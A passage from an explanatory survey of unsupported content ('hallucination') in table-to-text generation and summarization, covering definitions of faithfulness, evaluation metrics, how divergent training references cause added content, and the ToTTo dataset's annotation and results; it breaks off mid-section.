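# Unsupported content in text generated from tables and documents, and how faithfulness to the source is measured

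## What it means for a text to be supported by its source

Conditional text generation is the task of producing a text, *y*, that conveys what a given source, *x*, contains. In data-to-text generation, the source is a table, a database record or a set of measurements. For example, a program might write a report of a basketball game from its box score, which lists points, rebounds and other statistics for each team and player. In summarization, the source is a document, such as a news article, and the output is a shorter text with the same essential content.

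Open-ended writing has no source to be faithful to. A language model that continues a story has to invent, and Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) write in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* that open-ended generation "requires the model to hallucinate text". Researchers who work on stories worry more about dull or repetitive prose than about unsupported content. But the same kinds of model also write match reports and summaries, whose readers assume that the source supports every phrase.

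In conditional generation, a hallucination is any content in the output *y* that the source *x* does not support, even if that content is true. A text is faithful if it contains only what its source states or implies. Maynez and colleagues do not count paraphrases as hallucinations, nor anything a reader can infer from the document. Factuality is truth about the world, regardless of what the source contains.

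Researchers use these words loosely. Ji, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation*, point out that some researchers take the source itself as the "fact", which makes factuality and faithfulness the same thing. *TRUE* (2022), a comparison of automatic checking methods, uses "consistent", "grounded", "faithful" and "factual" as synonyms. It is better to keep the two ideas apart, since a text can have either quality without the other. Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input Data?*, gave language models deliberately falsified records, one of which dated the Battle of White Mountain to 2013. A sentence repeating that date would have been faithful but false. Llama 4 Scout instead wrote 1620, the true year, despite an instruction to preserve every value exactly, so its sentence was factual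 but unfaithful.

### Misrepresenting the source and adding to it

Maynez and colleagues illustrate the kinds of hallucination with a BBC article about the London mayoral race. According to the article, Zac Goldsmith, a Conservative member of parliament, had won his party's primary with 70% of 9,227 votes. His main rival was likely to be Labour's Sadiq Khan, and the sitting mayor, Boris Johnson, would step down the following year. Five summarization systems of the time each summarized the article in one sentence.

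One of the five sentences begins "Former London mayor Sadiq Khan". Khan, London and the office of mayor all appear in the article, but the system combined them in a way the article does not support. This is an intrinsic hallucination, which misrepresents information in the source. Another system's output names "UKIP leader Nigel Goldsmith" as the new mayor. The article mentions UKIP, a rival party, but no Nigel (the name presumably came from Nigel Farage, who led UKIP at the time). "Nigel" is an extrinsic hallucination, which adds information that is not in the source.

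A third system dated the election to 2016, a year the article does not give. The date is correct and also appears in the journalist's own summary. Maynez and colleagues call this kind of addition a factual hallucination. The same sentence described a nonexistent "Conservative MP Zac Goldwin" as seeking the Labour candidacy. Because one sentence can contain both true and false additions, a single judgment of the whole sentence does not distinguish them. Only one of the five outputs, "Zac Goldsmith has been chosen to contest the London mayoral election", stays within the article. This is roughly in line with the wider study, in which annotators found hallucinations in more than 70% of summaries.

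Intrinsic hallucinations can also be true. Suppose an article mentions both Barack Obama and the office of President of the United States without connecting them. A journalist who writes "President Obama" is correct, even though the article does not support combining the two.

The line between intrinsic and extrinsic hallucinations depends on whose definition one uses. Ji and colleagues call a hallucination intrinsic if it contradicts the source and extrinsic if the source neither supports nor contradicts it. Read strictly, this definition would swap the labels of the two London examples. "Former London mayor" would become extrinsic, because nothing in the article rules out that Khan had once been mayor, and "Nigel" would become intrinsic, because it conflicts with the first name in the article. For this reason alone, counts of the two types from different studies may not be comparable.

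Tables make the distinction easier to apply, because a reader can point to the cell. Ji and colleagues use a box score that includes these columns:

| Team | City | Wins | Losses | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rockets | Houston | 18 | 5 | 108 |
| Nuggets | Denver | 10 | 13 | 96 |

A generated report gives Houston's record as 18-4, but the table lists 5 losses, so the error is intrinsic. The report also includes the claim that Houston has won two straight games and six of its last seven. The table has no column for earlier games, so this claim is extrinsic, and the table alone cannot show whether it is true.

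### The "according to" test

Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021) tried to define the intuitive idea of support more precisely in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, using a framework called Attributable to Identified Sources (AIS). A statement *s* is attributable to *P*, the part of the source that is supposed to support it, if a generic hearer would, with a chosen level of confidence, affirm the sentence "According to *P*, *s*."

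The test needs a statement with a definite meaning, and many sentences lack one outside their context. In the framework's main example, a user asks a system for George Harrison's first solo album, and the system answers that it was *Wonderwall Music*, released in November 1968. The user then asks how old he was when it came out, and the system replies, "he was 25 years old". A reader can't affirm or deny "According to this encyclopedia, he was 25 years old" without knowing who "he" is. Replacing "he" with the name is not enough, because "George Harrison was 25 years old" was true for only one year of his life.

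Rashkin and colleagues therefore apply the test only to standalone propositions, which are declarative sentences that a hearer can interpret once the time of speaking is known. "George Harrison died over 15 years ago" qualifies, since the time of speaking fixes the meaning of "ago". Any other sentence must first be rewritten as its explicature, a linguistics term for a paraphrase that keeps the truth conditions of the original but makes sense with no preceding text. The explicature of the system's reply is that George Harrison was 25 years old when *Wonderwall Music* came out.

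The full definition has four conditions:

1. The system supplies *P* along with the sentence.
2. The sentence is interpretable in its context.
3. Its explicature is a standalone proposition.
4. The explicature passes the "according to" test.

A reply such as "the band was The Beatles" fails the second condition if the conversation has not mentioned a band, regardless of the source. Questions fail the third condition. Annotators follow the same order, judging interpretability before they see the source.

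In the Harrison case, *P* is an encyclopedia paragraph that gives Harrison's date of birth as 25 February 1943 and the release date of his debut solo album as November 1968. Subtracting the years gives 25, and his birthday falls before November, so he had already turned 25. The statement is therefore supported, even though the paragraph never gives his age. The number 25 does appear as a day of the month, so a program that only looked for matching numbers would mark the statement as supported for the wrong reason. If the paragraph had contained only the two years, Harrison could have been 24 or 25, and a careful hearer could not affirm the statement.

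Even this inference depends on the hearer's assumptions, such as that "his debut solo album" refers to Harrison. A second example from Rashkin and colleagues requires more background knowledge. A source gives running times of 178, 179 and 201 minutes for three films, and the candidate statement is that the *Lord of the Rings* trilogy lasts 558 minutes. The sum is correct, but the hearer must know that those three films make up the trilogy and assume that all three times are for the theatrical editions. The phrase "with a chosen level of confidence" allows such statements to count as supported but doesn't require it, so two evaluators could both follow the definition and disagree.

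When the source is a table, *P* includes the title and section headings as well as the cells, because a row of numbers often means little without that context. AIS does not measure whether the source is true. A statement copied accurately from an unreliable page passes, and Rashkin and colleagues leave source quality to a separate assessment.

### "Not in the data" and "false in the world"

An evaluator can also ignore the source and check the text against the world. Thomson and Reiter (2020), in *A Gold Standard Methodology for Evaluating Accuracy in Data-To-Text Systems*, present the choice through a sentence from a basketball report about the Phoenix Suns: "The Suns' next game will be on the road against the Boston Celtics." The system's input contained nothing about the next game. Under the "not in the data" standard the sentence is an error, and no fixture list can rescue it. Under the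 "false in the world" standard an annotator looks up the schedule. If the Suns really did go to Boston, there is no error, even though the system got there "by almost sheer luck". (In the game that Thomson and Reiter annotate, the Suns were due to play the Sacramento Kings at home, so both standards condemn the sentence. They part company only when the guess comes true.)

The two standards also differ on likely inferences. Suppose the data list a game as a Memphis Grizzlies home game but do not name the venue. A report that places the game in Memphis will nearly always be right, though the league occasionally stages games abroad. Thomson and Reiter hold that the "in the data" standard would always count the location as an error, while the other would do so only if the game took place elsewhere. Their claim about the "in the data" standard seems too strong. Under the AIS definition, a hearer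 who accepts a modest level of confidence might well affirm that, according to the data, the game was in Memphis. Evaluators who agree to judge by the source must still decide how much inference to allow.

Thomson and Reiter prefer to check a text against real-world facts rather than against its input, mainly because they think this fits what users want. They also have practical reasons. Annotators who know basketball can use their own knowledge and their usual websites, without checking whether each familiar fact also appears in the input. Different systems also receive different inputs, some of which include data from earlier games, so checking against the input would require a separate display for each system.

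*TRUE* argues for judging a text by its source because the source is the same for everyone, whereas truth in the "real world" depends on the knowledge, values and beliefs of whoever is judging. Ji and colleagues report that most of the literature treats even additions that may be true with caution, because nobody can verify them from the source. The Suns sentence suggests a further reason. Under the "false in the world" standard, the same system, given the same kind of input, makes an error one week and none the next, depending on a schedule it was never given. That difference matters to a newspaper reader, but it is noise to someone who wants to know how a system treats its source, so "not in the data" is the better standard for that purpose.

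Recent work continues to use it. In *Cross-Domain, Multi-Task Data-to-Text Generation without In-Domain Training Data* (2026), a language model marks spans of generated text as incorrect when they contradict the input data and as "not checkable" when the data neither confirm nor contradict them. Omissions do not count as errors. Thomson and Reiter's 2020 scheme also has a "not checkable" label, but it covers statements that an annotator cannot check against any available record, or cannot check in reasonable time. The Suns sentence is "not checkable" in the 2026 scheme but wrong in the 2020 one, so error tables from the two schemes are not comparable.

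The training data can also serve as a standard. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) concerns models trained under a formal limit on how much they may reveal about individual records. Its definition of hallucination excludes any correct claim that occurs somewhere in the training data, even if the source article lacks it. This definition suits a study of what models learn. Under it, the "2016" in the London summary would also not count as a hallucination if the training data included the date of the election.

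All of these standards classify statements as either supported or unsupported, but some statements are hard to classify. Reiter (2025), in *Defining hallucination is not straightforward*, describes a report that credits Marc Gasol with 18 points for the Grizzlies and then says Isaiah Thomas added 15. Thomas did score 15 points, but for the opposing team. Every number is in the table, yet the wording leads readers to believe that Thomas played for the Grizzlies. Reiter would count any statement that gives readers a false belief as a hallucination, and misleading wording also fails under the AIS guidelines for annotators.

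Whether a text is supported can also depend on what a word means, such as whether an attraction 10 km away is "close" or whether a team's "frontcourt" consists of two players or three. It can also depend on specialist knowledge. In a comment on Reiter's post, a reader noted that a summary may infer dependence on insulin from a record of type 1 diabetes, but not from a record of type 2. Some errors are also more serious than others. In a summary of a medical consultation, wrongly recording that the patient was vomiting could affect treatment, while making the same mistake about the patient's wife probably would not. A system with more hallucinations in total may therefore be safer if fewer of them do harm.

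In *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2026) try to cover the competing standards with one formula. An evaluator specifies a reference world (a document, a database or the real world), the part of it that the model can see, and a policy for conflicts between sources. Each claim in the output is true, false or unknown relative to these choices, and the output contains a hallucination if at least one claim is false. The formula resembles the "in the data" standard when the reference world is the source, and becomes the other standard when it is the real world.

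The fit is imperfect because Liu and colleagues do not automatically treat an unknown claim as a hallucination. A box score doesn't list the Suns' next opponent, so a claim about that opponent is unknown and is not counted, even though it is a textbook extrinsic hallucination. An evaluator could count it by declaring the source complete, so that anything the source omits is false. Applying the formula at least requires the evaluator to make that decision explicit.

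Researchers still disagree about what "hallucination" means. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, propose reserving the word for wrong answers that a model gives without expressing doubt. They audited 91 papers with "hallucination" in the title and found that only 35% defined the term as a confident or plausible error. Their definition would exclude an addition such as "2016", because it is true.

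### Overlap, entailment and agreement

Research on faithfulness uses a small set of metrics. The oldest compare a generated text with a reference, a text that a person wrote for the same source. Suppose the reference is "Houston beat Denver 108–96" and a system writes "Houston beat Denver 108–96 on Saturday". Four of the system's six words occur in the reference, so precision is 4/6. All four words of the reference occur in the output, so recall is 1. The F1 score combines precision *P* and recall *R* as 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*), which is 0.8 here.

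BLEU and ROUGE apply this idea to n-grams, runs of *n* consecutive words. BLEU, which began in machine translation, averages the precision of n-grams, usually of one to four words, and lowers the score of outputs shorter than the reference. ROUGE, the usual score for summaries, originally measured recall, though papers often report its F1 version. ROUGE-1 counts single words, ROUGE-2 counts pairs of consecutive words, and ROUGE-L uses the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in the same order, even if other words come between them.

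In their usual form, neither score uses the source. "Denver beat Houston 108–96" reverses the result of the game. It scores zero on pairs of words, but its precision and recall on single words are perfect, better than those of the version with the stray "Saturday". The London summaries show the same weakness, since the sentence that named "Nigel Goldsmith" as mayor scored 45.7 out of 100 on ROUGE-1, close to the 50.0 for a sentence that named the right man.

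Precision and recall also apply to units larger than words. When a text is split into claims, precision is the share of those claims that the source supports, and recall, also called coverage, is the share of the relevant source content that the text conveys. For an automatic checker that flags unsupported claims, precision is the share of its flags that are correct, and recall is the share of unsupported claims that it flags.

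Entailment models compare a text with its source. They are classifiers that take two passages, a premise and a hypothesis, and estimate whether a reader could reasonably infer the hypothesis from the premise. They assign probabilities to three labels: entailment, contradiction and neutral. When the source is the premise and the generated text is the hypothesis, entailment means that the source supports the text, while contradiction and neutral correspond closely to intrinsic and extrinsic hallucination as Ji and colleagues define them. Many of these models were trained on pairs of single sentences, which prepares them poorly for long articles. A text can also score highly without being useful because, as Maynez and colleagues point out, a document always entails its own first sentence.

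Human judgments are the yardstick for all these tools, and people disagree. The plain percentage of cases in which two annotators agree can flatter them. If each marks 90% of sentences as supported, and they do so independently of one another, they will agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of sentences by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

In the formula, *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance. If the expected agreement is 82%, an observed agreement of 90% gives a kappa of (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.44. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Fleiss' kappa and Krippendorff's alpha extend the idea to larger groups of annotators.

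For ratings on a scale, weighted kappa penalizes large disagreements more than small ones. Kochelka and colleagues used it to compare language-model judges with human annotators on a five-point faithfulness scale. One judge, DeepSeek V4 Pro Preview, came within one point of the human score on 80.9% of outputs, but its weighted kappa was only 0.555.

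## How training data teaches models to add unsupported content

A neural text generator learns from pairs of sources and references. The cheapest way to collect many pairs is to match texts that people have already written with tables on the same subject. WikiBio, a dataset of short biographies, pairs the infobox of a Wikipedia article (the panel of facts beside the text) with the article's opening. RotoWire pairs the box scores of basketball games with reports by sports journalists. The Wikipedia editors and journalists wrote what they knew about a person or a game rather than setting out to describe a table, and the table holds only some of what they wrote.

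### References that contain more than their tables

In *Handling Divergent Reference Texts when Evaluating Table-to-Text Generation*, Dhingra, Faruqui and colleagues (2019) call a reference divergent when it contains information that a reader cannot get from the table. Their example is Michael Dahlquist, whose infobox lists his dates and places of birth and death, his occupation (drummer) and his instrument. The WikiBio reference describes him as a drummer in the Seattle band Silkworm. That is true, but the infobox does not mention a band, so no system could be expected to produce the name from it alone.

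To find out how common such references are, Dhingra and colleagues showed each table and its reference to three crowd workers and took the majority verdict. Only 38% of the references kept to what a reader could infer from the table. The workers sometimes disagreed about what one can reasonably infer (Fleiss' kappa was 0.30), so the verdict on any single reference is unreliable, but the overall share seems reliable. In *Controlling Hallucinations at Word Level in Data-to-Text Generation*, Rebuffel, Roberti and colleagues (2021) used different annotators and a three-level scale, and only 32.0% of the references in their sample of 300 tables counted as factual.

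Dhingra and colleagues showed the crowd workers a table with two sentences and asked which sentence summarized it better. They told the workers to count any information from outside the table against a sentence, even if it was true. On a scale computed from these preferences, the references scored 0.20 and the best family of neural models scored 0.40. This is surprising because the models had learned from WikiBio references. Part of the reason is how developers train and run the models.

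In *Revisiting Challenges in Data-to-Text Generation with Fact Grounding*, Wang (2020) found that about 40% of the content of the journalists' reports in RotoWire does not directly match any record in the box score. Wang sorted the ungrounded sentences in 30 reports by type. About 44% were about history, such as recent games or career highs, and 21% were about the teams' schedules. The rest described moments during the game, judged a player or added up the statistics of several players. In the original report of the Houston game, the journalist wrote that the team had won two straight games and six of its last seven, a claim that counts as an extrinsic hallucination when a system makes it.

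Wang's 40% for RotoWire is the share of content that is ungrounded, while the 62% for WikiBio is the share of references with at least one addition. Wang also uses a strict standard, treating two players' combined points as ungrounded even though a reader can add them up from the box score.

People who are paid to write new references for a dataset also add unsupported content. For the E2E restaurant dataset, crowd workers described sets of attributes such as food, area and price range. Dušek, Howcroft and Rieser (2019), in *Semantic Noise Matters for Neural Natural Language Generation*, report that up to 40% of the E2E data leaves out or adds information. In an example reproduced in *An Extensive Evaluation of Factual Consistency in Large Language Models* (2024), the writer added that a restaurant "is reasonably priced", although the input gave no price. *Impact of Model Size on Fine-tuned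 LLM Performance in Data-to-Text Generation* (2024) attributes such additions partly to annotators' habit of interpreting data before they describe it. It gives the example of a reference in another dataset, WikiTableText, that includes the words "fun game" although no table cell supports them.

Summarization datasets have the same flaw. Kang and Hashimoto (2020), in *Improved Natural Language Generation via Loss Truncation*, classified 300 headlines from Gigaword, a collection of news stories, and found that 35% included facts missing from the text to be summarized. In one headline, Microsoft releases a software upgrade "Thursday", but the accompanying sentence does not mention a day.

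### The next opponent

Basketball reports often end by mentioning a team's next game. One journalist's report on Houston's win over Denver closed with Denver's home game against the San Antonio Spurs on Sunday. A box score contains no schedule, but systems trained on these reports learned to write such endings anyway. Thomson and Reiter (2021), in *Generation Challenges*, analyzed errors in the output of three such systems and concluded that they "simply guessed" the next opponent and the day, and usually guessed wrong. Name errors rose sharply in the last sentence of the systems' reports. The sample texts in *Data-to-text Generation with Entity Modeling* (2019) include two endings for the same game between the Atlanta Hawks and the Detroit Pistons, one sending Detroit to play the Bulls next and the other sending it to Cleveland.

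These guesses could in principle come from a general weakness of the systems. Thomson, Zhao and Sripada (2020), in *Studying the Impact of Filling Information Gaps on the Output Quality*, tested the effect of the information gap by filling it. They trained one system on the usual box scores and again on box scores with three extra entries, one for the current game and one for each team's next game. The new entries included the day of the week, the stadium and the names of both teams. The usual box scores lacked even the day of the current game, although reports routinely open with it. They used ten random starting points for each version of the data.

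A program then extracted facts from the generated reports and compared them with the data. The share of extracted facts that matched rose from about 0.70 to between 0.75 and 0.77, depending on when training stopped. Journalists' reports scored 0.92 on the same measure. The gain is statistically reliable, but the experiment does not separate the effect of the next game from that of the current one. Thomson and colleagues also question how well the measure tracks human judgment.

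Wang instead removed ungrounded sentences from the references. With the tables and all other settings unchanged, the share of correct facts on a similar measure rose in all three systems tested, from 74.8% to 79.9%, from 87.5% to 91.5% and from 91.9% to 93.1%. Wang also checked 246 sentences by hand from a system trained on an enlarged version of the trimmed data. Of these, 3.1% were ungrounded and 11.8% misstated something in the table. There was no matching check of a system trained on the original reports, so it is unclear exactly how much additions fell. Still, this is the pattern we would expect if additions come largely from the references and misreadings come from elsewhere.

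Thomson and colleagues point out that a system trained on trimmed reports no longer mentions the next game, which is a standard part of a basketball report.

### What maximum likelihood rewards

Developers usually train these models by maximum likelihood. They adjust the model's parameters, θ, to make the references as probable as possible given their sources:

maximize Σᵢ log *p*_θ(*y*ᵢ | *x*ᵢ)

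Here *x*ᵢ is a source and *y*ᵢ is its reference. A model generates one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so the log-probability of a reference is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, each given the source and the tokens before it. Training minimizes the average log loss, which is the negative of the reference's log-probability.

Kang and Hashimoto connect this loss to the behavior of human writers. Let *p*_ref(*y* | *x*) be the distribution of texts that people write for a source. Then

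KL(*p*_ref ‖ *p*_θ) = −E[log *p*_θ(*y* | *x*)] + E[log *p*_ref(*y* | *x*)]

where both averages are over human-written texts. The left side, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model is from the human writers, and it is zero only if the two distributions match. The last term does not depend on the model. Lowering the log loss therefore brings the model closer to the writers in everything they do, including their additions. No part of the formula checks whether the source supports the text.

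A small case shows the effect. Take 100 tables that list the same kinds of facts about football players, with no column for nationality. Suppose 60 of the references include the word "American", and the other 40 are worded the same way but leave it out. If the model gives the addition a probability of *q*, its average loss on this choice is

*L*(*q*) = −0.6 ln *q* − 0.4 ln(1 − *q*)

The derivative, −0.6/*q* + 0.4/(1 − *q*), is zero at *q* = 0.6, where the loss is lowest, at 0.67. Training thus penalizes the model for sticking to the table. A more faithful model, with *q* = 0.1, would have a loss of 1.42, and a perfectly faithful one, with *q* = 0, would have an infinite loss because it would assign zero probability to 60 of the references.

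How often the system then adds "American" depends on how it chooses its output. If it draws at random from the model's probabilities, it adds the word to about 60% of the texts, as the human writers did. If it always picks the most likely option, it adds the word every time, but it would never add the word if fewer than half of the references contained it.

This reversal may explain how models could be more factual than their own references on WikiBio. Rebuffel and colleagues found that 55.0% of one neural model's outputs were factual, compared with 32.0% of the references. Very few biographies mention the name Silkworm. Bands, clubs and dates of birth vary from person to person, so no particular one becomes likely when the table doesn't list it, and the model tends to leave it out. The model is more likely to reproduce additions that recur in the same form across many references, such as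 a common nationality.

A system may also name the next opponent, even though it changes from game to game. Suppose that 60% of reports end with a sentence about the next game, and that the opponent is equally likely to be any of the other 29 teams in the league. Each complete ending then has a probability of 0.6/29, or about 2%, while stopping without one has a probability of 40%. A program that chose the most probable whole text would leave the sentence out. But these systems build a text token by token and keep at most a handful of candidates. Where the sentence would begin, starting it has a probability of 60% and stopping has 40%, so the system starts it. After "The Suns' next game will be on the road against the", only a team name makes sense, and any name the system picks has about a one in 29 chance of being right.

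All of this assumes a calibrated model, one whose probabilities match the frequencies in its training data. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) presents calibration as a natural consequence of the log loss, because if rescaling some of a model's probabilities would lower the loss, further training should rescale them. It also notes that models may lose their calibration during later reinforcement learning. The 60% arithmetic is therefore a better guide to a model trained only on tables and references than to a current chat model.

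Dušek and colleagues' work on the E2E dataset is the clearest experiment on noisy training data, though it has more to do with omissions than additions. They left the human-written texts alone and used a script to correct the attributes in each input to match its text. They then trained the same systems on the original and the cleaned pairs. For a system called TGen, the rate of missing, added or wrong attributes fell from 4.27% to 0.12%. Nearly all of that drop came from omissions, which fell from 4.11% to 0.02%. Additions fell only from 0.14% to 0.10%, and a manual check of 100 outputs found none, even after training on the original data.

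The experiment shows that models learn to omit details that their references omit, but it gives little evidence about whether they also copy the references' additions. The worked case suggests that this is because E2E has about eight references for each input, so a detail that only a minority of writers add will rarely be the most likely choice.

Rare additions can still influence training, because the log loss has no upper limit. In Kang and Hashimoto's sample of headlines, the average loss was 34.3 for those that needed new facts and 20.5 for the others. By these averages, the 35% of headlines that needed new facts accounted for about 47% of the total loss. Over 80% of the headlines with a loss above 40 needed new facts, so Kang and Hashimoto drop the highest-loss examples during training. *Controlled Hallucinations* (2020) instead keeps them and gives the model a measure of how noisy each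 one is.

### How ToTTo's annotators cleaned the references

When a model trained on WikiBio makes an error, it is hard to know whether the model or the references caused it. In the blog post *ToTTo*, Parikh and Wang (2021) give the example of Constant Vanden Stock, a Belgian football player whom a neural model described as an American figure skater. A pattern learned from other biographies might explain "American", but it less easily explains why the model changed a football player into a figure skater.

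In *ToTTo*, a dataset by Parikh, Wang and colleagues (2020), a system receives a Wikipedia table with a few highlighted cells and has to write one sentence about them. The team wanted reference sentences that were faithful to the tables but still read like natural prose. People who write descriptions from scratch tend to produce monotonous sentences, so the team had annotators revise sentences from Wikipedia instead.

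Programs first matched tables with sentences in three ways, each of which supplied roughly a third of the examples. The first paired a sentence with a table on the same page if they shared a number, other than a date, with at least three nonzero digits. The second paired them if the sentence matched at least three cells in one row. The third followed hyperlinks between a sentence and a table on a "List of ..." page, which gave more varied but noisier pairs. The team left out infoboxes to avoid overlap with WikiBio.

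One of these pairs consisted of a table of the sprinter Gabriele Becker's international results and a sentence about her from Wikipedia. The sentence began "After winning the German under-23 100 m title" and then said she had been selected for the 1995 World Championships, individually and in the relay. An annotator first confirmed that the table was readable, as 99.5% of tables were, and then highlighted the cells that supported parts of the sentence. For Becker, these were the cells for the year, the championships and her two events. In about 30% of cases, the table supported no part of its sentence, and those pairs did not enter the dataset.

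Next, the annotator deleted every phrase that the table did not support, but could not add anything at this stage. Deleting the national title and Becker's selection left "she at the 1995 World Championships in both individually and in the relay". The annotator then replaced the pronoun with "Gabriele Becker" and added the verb "competed". The rules allowed only one such replacement per sentence, to discourage heavy rewriting. Finally, a second group of annotators corrected the grammar by removing the stray "in", so the final sentence reads "Gabriele Becker competed at the 1995 World Championships both individually and in the relay."

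Across the dataset, most of the change came from the deletions:

| Version of the sentence | Changed in this step | Average length in tokens | Similarity between annotators (BLEU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | – | 26.6 | – |
| After deletion | 85.3% | 15.9 | 82.19 |
| After replacing pronouns | 68.3% | 17.2 | 72.56 |
| After correcting grammar | 27.0% | 17.4 | 68.98 |

The last column compares different annotators' versions of the same sentence. Similarity falls at each step because the annotators have more freedom in wording, but their final versions still resemble one another much more than they resemble the original (BLEU 43.17). BLEU measures similarity in wording, so these figures do not measure how well the annotators agreed about support. Their disagreements over deletions were often about whether the table supported a verb.

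Agreement on the highlighted cells is more relevant. All three annotators chose exactly the same cells 73.74% of the time, and Fleiss' kappa was 0.856. They agreed on whether a table was readable 99.38% of the time, but kappa was only 0.646 because almost every table was readable, so they would have agreed on about 98% of tables by chance.

ToTTo has 120,761 training examples and 7,700 each for development and testing. WikiBio, which needed no annotators, has about 583,000 training examples. The typical ToTTo table has 87 cells, of which 3 are highlighted. Three annotators worked on each development and test example, so each has up to three references. The ToTTo team removed some training examples so that about half of the test tables have a set of column headers that never occurs in training.

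### How models trained on ToTTo performed in 2020

The strongest baseline was BERT-to-BERT, which reads the table with one copy of BERT, a language model from 2018, and writes the sentence with another. The usual BERT had learned from Wikipedia and a collection of books. Because Wikipedia contains the unrevised versions of ToTTo's test sentences, Parikh and colleagues also trained a version on the books alone. Annotators judged 500 random outputs from each of the two models:

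| | Fluent | Faithful | Faithful, familiar headers | Faithful, unfamiliar headers | Highlighted cells covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| References | 99.3% | 93.6% | 96.5% | 91.4% | 94.8% |
| BERT-to-BERT (Books) | 88.1% | 76.2% | 78.7% | 74.2% | 89.0% |
| BERT-to-BERT (Books and Wikipedia) | 87.3% | 73.6% | 81.1% | 66.6% | 87.3% |

Nearly a quarter of the Books model's sentences contained something unsupported. In the reference text for a table about the 1939 Currie Cup, a South African rugby competition, Western Province lost to Transvaal 17–6. The model was given the highlighted cells, their headers and the table's titles. It wrote that Western Province won, which contradicts the table, and added that this was the first Currie Cup, which is not in the table.

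The form of the input also mattered a great deal, at least on automatic scores. The Books model reached a BLEU score of 43.9 when it received the highlighted cells, their headers and the titles of the page and section. Without the titles it scored 36.9. With the full table and the titles it scored 26.8, and with the full table alone 20.9, even though a full table contains more information. The four formats ranked in the same order on PARENT, which compares the output with both the table and the references.

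Leaving out the titles can also make a model invent a name. In one example, only the page title in the input named the actor Michael Pillarella, who played Tommy in the film *Pizza Bagel*. The model named Pillarella when it was given the title, but gave the part to "harris" when it wasn't.

These older results come from models that were small even by the standards of the following year or two, and they do not show how often current systems add unsupported content.

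### Whether clean references are enough

Parikh and colleagues call their dataset "strong evidence" that neural models struggle with faithfulness even when the references are faithful. This is a sound practical warning, since about 24% of the Books model's outputs were still unfaithful after careful cleaning. However, training data may still have contributed to those errors.

Annotators who judged ToTTo's references as if they were system outputs found 6.4% of them unfaithful. That alone seems too little to explain an error rate almost four times as high. A well-fitted model that sampled its outputs would add unsupported content about as often as the references do, and one that picked the most likely output would usually do so less often. But the 6.4% comes only from examples that at least two of three annotators had found to be related to the table. The training examples did not go through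 that filter, so their references may be noisier.

The rule for judging faithfulness also favored the references. Annotators accepted a piece of information if either the table or another reference supported it. A model's addition could therefore pass if it happened to match a reference, so 76.2% is probably somewhat too high if the table is the only source. The rule was even more lenient toward references, because all the references for a table began as the same Wikipedia sentence. If two annotators had both failed to delete Becker's selection for the championships, each of their sentences would have counted as support for the other. The true share of unfaithful references could thus be higher than 6.4%, and the gap between references and models smaller than it looks.

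BERT's earlier training may also be a source of unsupported content, since no one had cleaned the books or Wikipedia articles it learned from. The comparison between the two versions hints at this. They did not differ significantly overall, but on tables with unfamiliar headers, the version trained on Wikipedia was faithful 66.6% of the time, compared with 74.2% for the Books version, even though having seen the original sentences might have helped it. Perhaps it reproduced phrases from its earlier training when the table was unfamiliar. Neither version was trained only on clean pairs, so the comparison cannot show how a model trained that way would behave.

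More seriously, a reference can be faithful to the full table but include details that the model's input doesn't support. The annotators could see the whole table, while the best-scoring models received only the highlighted cells with their headers and titles. One reference gives the 1956 motorcycle Grand Prix season six races, a number that a reader gets by counting rows or columns, but the model wrote "eight". In a sample of 100 references, 21% required some reasoning, 13% required a comparison across rows, columns or cells, and 12% required background knowledge. When the necessary cells were missing from the input, training rewarded the model for producing details it could not work out, much as training on RotoWire rewards a model for naming the next opponent.

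Later work on ToTTo's political tables supports this explanation. Sundararajan, Sripada and Reiter (2024), in *Improving Factual Accuracy of Neural Table-to-Text Output by Addressing Input Problems*, trained two sizes of the language model T5 on ToTTo and checked 754 outputs from each by hand. The smaller model made factual errors in 17% of its outputs and the larger one in 11%. Many of the errors came from problems in the input. Some cells combined several candidates and their votes, some columns had only a plus or minus sign as a header, and sometimes the necessary cells were not highlighted.

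In the 1996 election for the District of Columbia's U.S. House seat, for example, Eleanor Holmes Norton won 90% of the vote and Sprague Simonds won 7.54%. The highlighted cells included both names but only Simonds's percentage. Llama 2 13B, a general-purpose model from Meta, attributed the 7.54% to Norton and invented 22.38% for Simonds. Once the researchers added Norton's party and percentage to the input, the model got both results right.

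Sundararajan and colleagues corrected the inputs for the 210 outputs in which the T5 models had made errors. Errors fell by 62% for the smaller model and 57% for the larger. On 40 of the harder cases, they fell by 52% for Llama 2 7B and 76% for Llama 2 13B. The Llama models were prompted rather than trained on ToTTo's references, so those references cannot have caused their errors. The reductions would probably be smaller across the whole dataset, because the researchers chose cases that had gone wrong and some corrections also made the task easier by removing minor candidates. But the results show that faulty inputs can cause errors even when the references are clean.

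The most direct test would be to train one model on ToTTo's original sentences and an identical model on the revised sentences, then have people judge the outputs of both. Rebuffel and colleagues trained several models on the original sentences, and annotators rated 20.6% of a standard model's outputs as fully factual. They did not report results for the same model trained on the revised sentences, and their models were older designs without BERT's pretraining, so this figure cannot be compared with Parikh and colleagues' 76.2%.

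Models can also learn to produce errors from clean data. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) proves that, even if the training data contains no errors, a calibrated model will state false facts of a kind it cannot work out from anything else in that data. The rate is close to the share of such facts that occur exactly once in the training data. The theorem concerns models that recall facts without a source, so it does not apply to a number that a system can copy from a cell. It is more relevant when a text calls for something the table lacks, such as the opponent in a team's next game. Clean reference texts can teach a model to leave out a sentence that needs such a fact.

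## How models depart from a source they have been given

Flawed references cannot explain every unsupported phrase. Other explanations start from what happens while a trained model writes.

To write each token, a model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, based on the source *x* and the tokens it has already written, and a decoding rule picks one. The probability of the whole text is the product of these steps:

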